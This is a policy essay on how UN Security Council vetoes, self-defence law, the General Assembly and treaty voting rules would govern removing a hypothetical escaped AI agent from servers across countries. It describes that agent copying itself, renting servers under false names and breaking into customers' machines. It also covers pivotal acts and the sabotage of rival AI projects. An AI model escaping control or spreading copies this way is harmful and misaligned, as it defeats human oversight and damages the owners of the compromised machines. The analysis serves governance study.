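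In 2005, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Council of 25 members, with six new permanent seats and four new elected ones, in which fourteen votes would pass a resolution. In a simple model where members vote yes or no at random, a draft passes 2.6% of the time in today's Council. Under the proposal, it would pass 2.3% of the time if none of the ten new members had a veto, and about 0.05% of the time if the six permanent ones did. Real governments agree far more often than this, but new vetoes could make it much harder for the Council to pass resolutions, whereas new seats alone would make little difference.

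A larger Council would be unanimous less often, and unanimity seems to be a good part of what governments want from it. If 89% of resolutions pass unanimously with 15 members, and each member decides independently, the figure with 25 would be about 82%. More elected members would also mean more votes for sale. In an AI crisis, states might offer access to defensive services in exchange for votes, and a poor country could hardly turn that down.

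A larger body would also be slower, because ten more governments would need instructions before they could vote. If that took an extra twelve hours, an agent doubling every six hours would have four times as many copies by the time of the vote. Governments could avoid most of this delay by consulting widely on the standing rules before an emergency and leaving a small body to apply them. The excluded states would then have a say on what operators may read or delete, which is where it would help them most.

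Allocating seats by size can exclude small countries. Wang proposes replacing the Council's ten elected seats with sixteen associate permanent seats for the remaining members of the Group of 20, a forum of large economies that includes the African Union and the European Union. This would reflect today's distribution of power, as he argues, but a small country outside those two unions could no longer win even a two-year term.

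### Consent in the test case

The unprotected state is almost certainly better off consenting to the defender's entry before the Council acts. If the state consents, the defender can enter its servers without a Chapter VII resolution, and the state can bargain over the terms. It could insist that its own technicians watch the operators, that no government files be copied and that the defender leave by a set date. Once the Council has authorized entry without the state's consent, the state has much less to bargain with.

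An invitation would also be faster than any vote, but the government could withdraw it while copies were still hidden on the servers. The defender might ask for a minimum period, say thirty days, during which the host could restrict the operators but not expel them. A government that feared a harsher Council resolution might accept this, but its consent might then not be fully voluntary.

An ally of a permanent member would make the same calculation from a stronger position, since that member might veto the resolution. A permanent member itself has the least reason to invite anyone, and no resolution can force it to.

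The companies hosting the agent's servers could act sooner than any of the three governments. The agent rented the servers under false names, which most hosting companies' contracts forbid, so the companies could suspend the accounts the same afternoon without asking the Council or, in most countries, their own government. They would need someone to tell them which accounts to suspend, and some protection if the list turned out to be wrong. The customers whose machines the agent had broken into are harder to deal with, because they have not breached their contracts and may not want a stranger's software on their computers, even if it is meant to help.

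## Acting without the Council

When the Council refuses to authorize an operation, the government that wanted it might go ahead anyway. Political scientists call what a state can do after a refusal, alone or with allies, its outside option. Some outside options have a legal basis, but states have often acted without one when they had the means.

### When self-defence allows force

Article 51 lets a state under armed attack defend itself without a vote until the Council has taken measures. A permanent member can veto those measures, so in practice it can keep claiming self-defence for as long as it likes.

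Customary law adds two conditions. Force must be necessary, which means that peaceful alternatives are unavailable or exhausted, and it must be proportionate. Lawyers trace both conditions to December 1837, when forces from British Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

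Some governments, including the American one, take Webster's words to permit anticipatory self-defence, which means striking first when an attack is about to happen. Others insist on the Charter's text and require an actual attack. Very few accept preventive self-defence against a danger that might develop later. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Council unanimously condemned the attack. The United States held at the time that a state's capacity to destroy another was not enough to justify force against it, according to *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* in Just Security, an online law journal.

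Osirak is an awkward precedent for an AI defender because an agent that could do great harm but has not yet done any is more like the reactor than an advancing army. Even a hostile cyber operation generally counts as an armed attack only if its scale and effects resemble those of a conventional attack. An agent that shut down hospitals and killed patients might qualify, but one that copies itself and rents servers would not. The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably didn't qualify either.

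The defender might do better to argue that deleting a program is not a use of force. The defender would still be interfering in another country, but the general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, excuse some otherwise unlawful acts on grounds of necessity. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. Necessity fits the removal of a few files much better than Article 51 does. But a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, which could rule out the country whose laboratory let the agent escape.

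### Hosts that are "unwilling or unable"

In 1837, the United States had failed to stop the rebels from using its territory, but it had not attacked Canada itself. Governments that strike armed groups abroad now often argue that they don't need the host state's consent if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. The United States used this argument in September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. It told the UN that Iraq had asked for help and that Syria could not or would not stop attacks on Iraq from Syrian territory.

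Several American allies adopted the argument. Syria protested, and Mexico questioned at an informal Council meeting in 2021 whether Article 51 allows it. The International Court of Justice has also been cautious about blaming governments for what armed groups do. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, the court accepts that a state commits an armed attack if it sends a group to carry one out, but not if it merely supplies weapons or logistics, and a government that unknowingly hosts a rogue program has done far less than that.

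Supporters of the doctrine can fairly ask what else a victim should do while a group attacks it from a country with no working police. But the victim judges whether the host is unwilling or unable, and a host that wants a week to investigate could look unwilling to a defender who thinks it has a day. Governments have also applied the doctrine selectively, to countries such as Syria and never to a permanent member.

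### The strikes on Iran

The United States has recently interpreted Article 51 very broadly. On 22 June 2025, nine days after Israel attacked Iran, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the US Mission to the United Nations claimed collective self-defence of Israel and said the strikes aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), Iran objected that Article 51 applies only if an armed attack occurs.

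The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Article 51 requires a state to report its measures immediately, but the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) came ten days later. The letter described the war as the latest stage of an ongoing conflict and argued that Iran's conduct since 1979 had to be considered in judging how imminent the threat was. In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, added that a state need not keep reassessing necessity and proportionality while a conflict continues.

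This argument is weak. As Just Security points out, President Trump had declared the June 2025 war officially over, and Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country since then. The United States could point to more than a hundred attacks on its forces by Iran and groups it backed between 2021 and 2024, but had not shown that Iran was legally responsible for the groups' attacks. If an ongoing conflict were enough to justify force, a state that struck unlawfully once could cite the resulting conflict to justify striking again. An AI defender whose first entry was justified could use the same reasoning to claim permanent permission to enter.

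Both sides claimed the right of self-defence. On the day of the attack, Iran told the Council that it would respond under Article 51 against American bases in the region, according to the United Nations' *10112th Meeting (PM)*. Bahrain, which Iranian strikes had already hit, reserved its own right to respond.

Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes two drafts that the Council put to a vote on 11 March. Bahrain's draft condemned Iran's strikes on its Arab neighbours and did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. It passed with thirteen votes, while Russia and China abstained. Russia's draft urged all parties to stop fighting. It got four votes in favour, two against (the United States and Latvia) and nine abstentions.

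As with Russia's draft on Western Sahara, the American vote against Russia's draft on the Iran war was not a veto, because the text was five votes short of the nine it needed. Several reports, including Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026), called it one. After a real veto, the Council's president announces the reason. Brunnstrom (2026) reported that after Russia and China vetoed a draft on the Strait of Hormuz in April, Bahrain's foreign minister told members that it had failed "owing to the negative vote of a permanent member".

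Most Council members, including Britain and France, declined to support a ceasefire call that named no one, so the United States didn't need its veto. Headlines reporting a veto give the false impression that a majority wanted to restrain all sides and that one country prevented it. A veto would also have obliged the General Assembly to debate the American vote within ten working days.

Domestic institutions did not end the war either. The Senate rejected a resolution to halt it in September (AP, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war*, 2026). Two months later, Iran said in a statement to the Council that more than 5,000 people had died in both wars (Mehr News, *Tehran denounces Washington’s unprovoked attack against Iran*).

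### What the General Assembly can do

When a veto keeps the Council from acting, a government can take its case to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. The Assembly created the procedure in November 1950, when the Council was deadlocked over Korea. It allows the Assembly to take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including armed force against a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

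Either the Security Council or the General Assembly can start the procedure. The Council needs nine votes, and no veto applies because the decision is procedural. In March 2026, Russia and China could not block a briefing on Iran sanctions because they lost a procedural vote by eleven to two, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In the Assembly, a simple majority can call an emergency session, which can open within 24 hours. The Assembly's recommendations then need two-thirds of the members present and voting.

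The Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly five, by Security Council Report's count. The Council's most recent referral, in February 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, was its first in forty years.

The Assembly can only make recommendations because UN members promised to carry out the Council's decisions but not the Assembly's. The Charter also requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs enforcement action to the Council. The Assembly has used the Uniting for Peace procedure to recommend force only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN operation in Korea. Lawyers still disagree about whether that added anything to what the Council had already decided. On one view, the Assembly can encourage states to defend a country under attack, which Article 51 already lets them do, but it cannot make an attack lawful if the Charter forbids it.

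General Assembly recommendations work best when willing governments could already act lawfully but need a common plan. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up. But political support can fade. In March 2022, 141 countries voted to deplore the invasion. In February 2026, a resolution on the war got 107 votes and the United States abstained, according to Mehr News' *UNGA resolution on Ukraine fails to promote lasting peace*.

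If an AI agent escaped, the General Assembly could ask every country to remove it from their own servers and to invite outside help if they lacked the skills. Countries need no special permission to do either. The Assembly could not give a defender the right to enter a country that refused.

### Coalitions without a mandate

NATO's war over Kosovo began on 24 March 1999 and lasted 78 days. The Council had found in September 1998 that the fighting there threatened peace in the region, but it had not authorized force. NATO governments argued that Yugoslav forces were attacking Kosovo's Albanian majority and that a likely veto should not prevent anyone from helping the Albanians. Two days into the bombing, Russia asked the Council to demand an end to it, but the Council rejected the proposal by twelve votes to three.

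In 2000 an independent commission set up by Sweden called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". The commission was honest about the law, but its phrase leaves open who decides what is legitimate. The results were mixed. Yugoslav forces expelled about 850,000 Kosovo Albanians, most of them after the bombing began, and nearly all returned home after those forces withdrew. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians.

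The invasion of Iraq had less support. In November 2002 the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, saying that Iraq had wasted this chance. France announced that it would vote against it whatever the circumstances, and the sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March. The invasion began three days later.

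The sponsors of the 2003 draft resolution on Iraq had only one other declared supporter, Bulgaria, and so were well short of the nine votes they needed. Britain blamed France's threat to veto the resolution. Without that threat, the coalition would have had to explain why it was invading without a majority. As Just Security notes, the American government argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, which on its reading revived the Council's earlier authorization of force, and did not claim preventive self-defence.

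In both cases the Council adjusted to what the coalition had done. It set up an administration in Kosovo in June 1999, and in May 2003 it recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers in Iraq. If it had refused to deal with the results, it would have punished the people living there. But a state that expects the Council to adjust afterward has less reason to wait for its permission.

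A newer argument goes further than the one made for Kosovo. A Just Security article on the Iran war discusses a possible "right to self-preservation", under which international law could not stop a state from protecting itself against an existential threat. The International Court of Justice came close to this position in 1996, when it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. An AI defender would surely make this argument, sometimes with good reason, but the state that feels threatened would be judging its own danger.

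### What a credible threat does to the vote

The states that opposed these wars might have obtained better terms by authorizing a limited version. Erik Voeten modelled this choice in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) to explain why permanent members in the 1990s approved operations they apparently disliked. He argues that a refusal does not always preserve the status quo. If a powerful state can credibly threaten to act alone, the others may accept a compromise they would otherwise veto.

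Suppose policy runs from 0 (no action) to 100 (full enforcement). A powerful state wants 100, and an objector with a veto wants 10. Each loses one point for every unit between its preference and the result.

If the powerful state has no outside option, a veto leaves policy at 0, and the objector loses 10 points. The objector will therefore accept any policy up to 20, where it also loses 10 points, and veto anything higher. At best, the powerful state gets a policy of 20 and loses 80 points.

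Now suppose the powerful state can impose 100 by itself and would rather do so than leave policy at 0, even though it would lose 30 points in money, allies and reputation. A veto now leads to 100, where the objector loses 90, so the objector does better with any resolution below 100. The powerful state does better with any resolution above 70. Both would therefore prefer a resolution at 85 to unilateral action, though the objector would have vetoed it without the threat.

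| Cost of acting alone | Would the powerful state act alone after a veto? | Resolutions both prefer to the result of a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | No | Between 0 and 20 |
| 30 | Yes | Between 70 and 100 |
| 5 | Yes | Between 95 and 100 |

Once the threat to act alone is credible, the objector can win concessions only up to the point where the other side would do better acting alone. The events of November 2002 fit the model well. American preparations for war helped persuade France and Russia to accept tougher weapons inspections than they had wanted, and inspectors returned to Iraq after four years away.

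The model is worse at explaining why France then refused the second resolution, although the invasion was plainly coming. An objector may gain something from the refusal itself, such as popularity at home or the satisfaction of making a rival bear the full burden. If France valued refusing at 10 points in the example, it would reject anything above 90. If it valued refusing at more than 30, no compromise would be possible. Anews' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026) reports that China's ambassador gave another reason in the debate on the Hormuz veto, saying that the Council must not provide "a veneer of legitimacy" for unauthorized operations. An objector who thinks a resolution will only make the other side bolder has nothing to gain from a compromise.

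### A defender that hardly needs the Council

A state or company that could perform a pivotal act, stopping all its rivals from building dangerous AI in a single move, would have an extremely strong outside option. It would need no bases, no overflight rights and perhaps no allies. If acting alone left it only 5 points worse off, the Council could win at most a small concession, and an objector who valued refusal at more than 5 points would block even that. A strong outside option therefore makes agreement harder to reach and less useful to the objector.

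Such a defender might still want approval. Despite American power, Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States over Iran to avoid taking part in a war they considered illegal, Just Security reports. A defender with approval could also expect more help from local technicians and fewer lawsuits. But the defender would be asking the Council to endorse a decision the defender had already made. Members could criticize the plan and perhaps obtain promises about data or compensation, but they could not stop it.

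Article 51 gives the right of self-defence to states, not companies, and in most countries a company that breaks into other people's computers commits a crime, even if it means well. Its government could prosecute it, hire it or ignore the intrusion. The state would be responsible for an operation its government directed, but victims would find state responsibility much harder to prove if officials had merely failed to ask what the company was doing.

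All this depends on one actor being far ahead. If several actors have similar services, each can obstruct the others, and acting alone becomes difficult again.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal aims to deter states from acting alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain the power to dominate it. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the leading states.

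The threatened measures form a ladder, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs. If these failed, a state could attack power supplies or, at the top of the ladder, bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make the ladder clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection, so that nobody would attack a harmless project by mistake.

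In the bargaining example, a threat of sabotage could increase what a state loses by acting alone from 5 points to 30 and reopen the range from 70 to 100. Only states able to carry out the threat would have something like a veto over each other's most ambitious projects, and there would probably be even fewer of them than there are permanent members of the Council.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act, because a software breakthrough, unlike a missile silo, may leave nothing for satellites to see. Supporters reply that the largest training runs need enormous data centres, and that spies and defectors will reveal much of the rest. This reply is reasonable while progress depends on such data centres, but it is less so once a stolen or copied model can run elsewhere.

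Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a developer, which can keep backups, spread its work over many sites and bury the important ones. Defenders of the scheme say that delay is useful if states spend it negotiating, and that a saboteur can strike again. Iran illustrates both points. The American government called its June 2025 strikes there a resounding success. Talks followed, but eight months after the strikes the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a war that was partly over the same nuclear programme. According to Omani mediators, the talks were due to continue the following week.

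The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. Mutual assured destruction works because each side can retaliate after an attack, so neither has to strike first. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so governments have a reason to act quickly, and one that is losing the race may believe it has only days left. Supporters answer that this temptation exists with or without a formal doctrine, and that clear warnings make it less dangerous. They are probably right that silence would be worse, but a frightened government can't learn from a warning how much time it has.

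The scheme has the same legal weakness as the attack on Osirak, because the target has capability but has not attacked anyone. It also complicates AI stabilization, because services strong enough to stop every dangerous agent would look to a rival very much like a bid for dominance, and the rival might sabotage them. Threats against a government's data centres also cannot deter an escaped agent that nobody commands.

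### Deadlock in the test case

Suppose a permanent member hosts copies of the agent and has vetoed entry to its servers, and the defender is another permanent member. The deadlock would probably lead to open action in one country, bargaining in another and official inaction in the third.

The defender would go into the unprotected state first. It could claim self-defence or necessity on the ground that the government was unable to remove the copies. That claim would be doubtful if the agent had not yet harmed anyone, but the state could not stop the operation and would find few governments willing to fight over it. The state might well invite the defender in at the last moment to get some say over the terms.

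With the ally, the outcome depends on whether its patron believes that the defender will enter anyway. If it does, Voeten's model suggests that the patron may prefer a deal, such as having its own technicians clear the ally's servers while the defender watches. If the patron thinks the defender is bluffing, it will refuse.

Nobody is likely to enter the permanent member's servers openly, because that member has nuclear weapons and could treat the entry as an attack. The defender's supporters could turn to the General Assembly, which might meet within a day and ask the member to clear its machines. The member could ignore the request, and if the copies doubled every six hours, there would be sixteen times as many after a day.

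Meanwhile the defender would have to keep clearing copies from two countries as more arrived from the third, so it would have a strong motive to enter the third secretly. Unlike an army, an AI service might cross the border unnoticed, and a government acting in secret would not send the Council the report that Article 51 requires. Inspectors would have no records, and the companies whose files disappeared would not know whom to sue.

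If the host found the defender's software in its networks, it could not easily tell whether the software was meant to delete the agent or to steal secrets. The defender could lower the risk of a misunderstanding by warning the host privately and offering proof of where the agent's copies were. The warning would also give the host time to lock the defender out, though a host that took the proof seriously might use that time to remove the copies itself.

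## Voting rules designed to avoid the veto

Governments and scholars have proposed several ways to keep decisions collective while changing who can block them: abolishing the veto for one subject, letting action go ahead unless members vote to stop it, penalizing states that act on false claims, and reducing the number of states that can block a decision.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Council's eleven members and Canada. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had fewer than a dozen. On 14 June its delegate to the commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for controlling the technology.

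Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that produced the explosive material. It would license and inspect safer uses. Baruch took this design from a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public official, oversaw that spring. Their advisers did not trust inspection alone, because a national plant making reactor fuel could also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, anyone else running one would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to prove what the plant was for.

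Baruch also wanted the treaty to list serious offences, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and to set penalties for them. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He limited this demand to atomic energy. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said, meaning that the time between a violation and an attack might be too short for a long discussion. Supporters of AI stabilization have the same worry about an agent that copies itself.

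Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan in which countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Under Baruch's plan, by contrast, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Gromyko's plan relied mainly on each government to punish violators under its own laws, and he rejected any change to the veto.

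The two sides later moved closer on the question of inspections. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto would not apply to the daily work of control commissions, so no government could use it to obstruct an inspection. But he still wanted the veto to apply to punishment. At the end of the month the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet agreement to become a treaty. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft Council resolution approving the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own atomic bomb.

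Most historians don't put the main blame for the plan's failure on the veto clause. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows how committed Stalin already was to getting the bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, days before the commission voted. The plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors and put Soviet mines under an authority in which American allies had a majority. It would also have left the United States as the only country that knew how to make a bomb.

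Even so, the clause did some harm. Acheson thought Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could punish it only by going to war, and each would decide for itself whether to fight. A written penalty might have deterred smaller countries, but the clause also gave the Soviet Union an easy public reason to refuse a plan it disliked on other grounds.

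### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a less direct way around the veto. It bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country.

1. The accuser names the site and its concern in a request to the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 elected members and no vetoes.
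2. The Executive Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Three-quarters of all members must vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
3. The host gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.
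4. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours. To protect unrelated secrets, the host can negotiate limits on what they see, such as covering equipment or logging off computers.

Stopping an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the 41 members, so any eleven can ensure it goes ahead by not voting to stop it. A deadlock therefore favours enforcement, as it does with snapback. If all members voted at random, an inspection would go ahead 99.9% of the time, whereas a Security Council draft would pass 2.6% of the time in the same model.

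The convention makes it hard to block an inspection, but it doesn't guarantee a punishment. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights and recommend sanctions. It refers especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto binding measures. Molotov accepted a similar division in 1946, in which the veto applied to punishment but not to inspectors.

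No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the convention, but has not asked for one. A request would show the accused government how much the accuser knew, and the accused could clean up the site in the days before inspectors entered. If the inspectors then found nothing, a guilty government would look innocent. The accused might also retaliate by demanding to see a sensitive site in the accuser's country. Members can instead ask each other for explanations, which draws less attention. After almost thirty years without a request, the first one would look like a very hostile act.

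The great powers were never fully comfortable with the rule either. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at short notice almost anywhere, but later backed away from this to protect its own secret facilities. The 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A refusal would keep the inspectors out, though it would probably violate the convention.

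Supporters can argue that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if nobody carries it out. This may be true, but the record would look the same if everyone were afraid to use such inspections. The OPCW's routine inspections have clearer results. By July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

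For AI, a reversed vote would work better if inspections were common. A treaty could require every member with large data centres to accept several inspections a year, some chosen at random. A request would then seem less like an accusation, and an inspection that found nothing would not embarrass anyone.

### Making states answer for false claims

Challenge inspections deal with evidence. Military action against a danger that is not yet imminent is a harder problem, which Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane address in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They argue that such action can sometimes be justified to protect people's basic rights, but that a state should not judge its own case. They also consider the Council's existing procedure inadequate, because a veto can block justified action and nobody has to answer for a bad decision.

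Under their scheme, a state that wanted to use preventive force would first present its evidence and plans to other states and agree to an impartial review after the operation. Reviewers would check whether the danger was real and the force proportionate. If the state had made false claims or used disproportionate force, it would face penalties, such as paying compensation. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democratic countries, which would require the same kind of review.

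The penalty could discourage weak claims. Suppose a government gains 1 unit from acting, whether or not its claim is true, and loses 4 units if reviewers find the claim false. At 95% confidence in its claim, the government faces an expected penalty of 0.2 units and will act, but at 60% the expected penalty is 1.6 units and it will not. The expected penalty equals the gain at 75% confidence.

The example also shows the scheme's main weakness. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may value acting at 100 units, and a penalty of 4 will not stop it. A powerful state could also refuse to pay. If the scheme had existed in 2003, reviewers would have had plenty of evidence that the American claims about Iraqi weapons were wrong, but it's hard to see who would have collected compensation from the United States. Requiring a deposit before the operation would help, though a state able to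 act alone might refuse to make one.

Reviewers would also struggle to judge whether an operation had succeeded, since a prevented danger leaves little evidence of what it would have done. An AI operation would be easier to judge because independent experts could test a frozen copy of the agent afterwards, provided the operators were not the only people holding one.

The coalition of democracies is the most doubtful part of the proposal. Democracies may be better at exposing official lies, but they were divided over the invasion of Iraq. The coalition would also exclude China, which builds some of the most capable AI systems and would have no reason to respect the coalition's decisions.

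### A council of two

An AI proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, takes the opposite approach to membership. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that gives the decisive votes to the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want governments to prevent it until people learn how to build it safely, which may take decades.

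The draft limits training, in which developers use large amounts of data and computing power to adjust a model. It would ban any new training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Some models available in 2025 had already exceeded the higher limit. Countries would also have to find existing AI chips and put any group with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full capacity, would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

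The draft treats unauthorized development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says, so inspectors who find a large unmonitored cluster do not have to prove what its owner was doing. The reasoning is similar to that of Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers.

An Executive Council, initially the two governments, would set policy and the budget. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. The Executive Council could invite other members to its discussions and might later admit some of them. Scher and colleagues argue that having few decision-makers makes the agreement more responsive. Two veto holders are also more likely to agree than five (81% versus 59% in the earlier example).

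But what a refusal does depends on the decision.

- Approving training. An American and a Chinese inspector must both consent before a run above the lower limit begins. If either refuses, the run cannot start, so this veto favours caution.
- Tightening the limits. The director-general can do this alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.
- Overruling the technical body. Either government can veto its decisions, which would seem to include an order to pause a training run.
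- Challenge inspections. Both governments must agree before inspectors visit a suspected site.

The last rule is a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model but reverse its voting rule. Stopping an inspection takes a large majority of the OPCW's members, but under the draft a single government can do it. The draft does not require a suspected government to recuse itself, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

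Defenders of the draft can point out that both governments would have other ways to check on each other. The draft protects whistleblowers, gives both countries all the technical body's information, and forbids members from interfering with lawful satellite surveillance and similar monitoring. Neither government would sign without such assurances. This answer is reasonable for those two governments, but it doesn't help a third country that suspects one of them and has no spy satellites.

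The thirty-day rule could also let either government weaken the agreement by refusing to update its limits. The draft cites an estimate that each year developers need only a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability. Restrictions on research are supposed to slow that trend, but if they fail, the limits will have to keep falling.

Enforcement would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a dangerous project. The draft calls these steps Protective Actions and includes a dispute-settlement procedure meant to keep unnecessary actions rare. Members would be expected to support, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against non-members. But two governments cannot give each other the legal right to attack a third that never joined. They would still need to be acting in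 self-defence or have the Security Council's authorization.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose building up to the agreement in stages. They also admit that the United States would lose its lead in AI. The agreement makes sense for a government that fears a superintelligence more than it fears a rival, but neither government has shown that it does.

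### A cap on computing power

A shorter draft treaty, proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), leaves the voting rule open. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to develop and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. It would also ban AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks, however little computing it needed. Governments would report where their large concentrations of chips are, set up a hotline between leaders, and regularly test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run.

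Members would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency to enforce the treaty. The agency would adjust the limits and study how to control powerful systems, and it could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build them safely. Miotti does not say who would govern the agency or how they would vote. This is an understandable omission in a first draft, but governments would fight most over the voting rule. A duty to negotiate can achieve little, as the promise in Article 43 of the Charter to negotiate "as soon as possible" shows.

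Until the agency existed, governments would report suspected violators to the Security Council. These reports would give the Council better information but leave its voting rule unchanged, so a permanent member could still veto measures against its own developers, who are the most likely to exceed the cap.

Miotti had also proposed a more ambitious plan with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only organization allowed to develop advanced AI, much as Baruch's authority would have been the only one allowed to run dangerous atomic plants. They set aside whether a ban on all other development was politically feasible and what rules would enforce it. A single laboratory could end the race between states, but whoever controlled it could perform a pivotal act, so its voting rule would matter even more than the Security Council's.

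### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to much less. On 20 September in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials and kept chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the purpose almost identically, as exchanging views on risks and benefits, though the American statement uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese statement uses "AI".

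On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

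Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested sending one when an AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The escaped agent in the test case would meet Triolo's standard as soon as it broke into a machine in either country, but might not meet Chan's until it was too late to contain the agent. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

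Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The governments did not put this in a written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). They also have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

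The understanding could affect AI stabilization if a military ran the defence. Services that suspend thousands of foreign machines within minutes cannot wait for a person to approve each suspension. The two governments would have to decide whether suspending them is a major military operation, and whether a person who approved the rules beforehand counts as involved.

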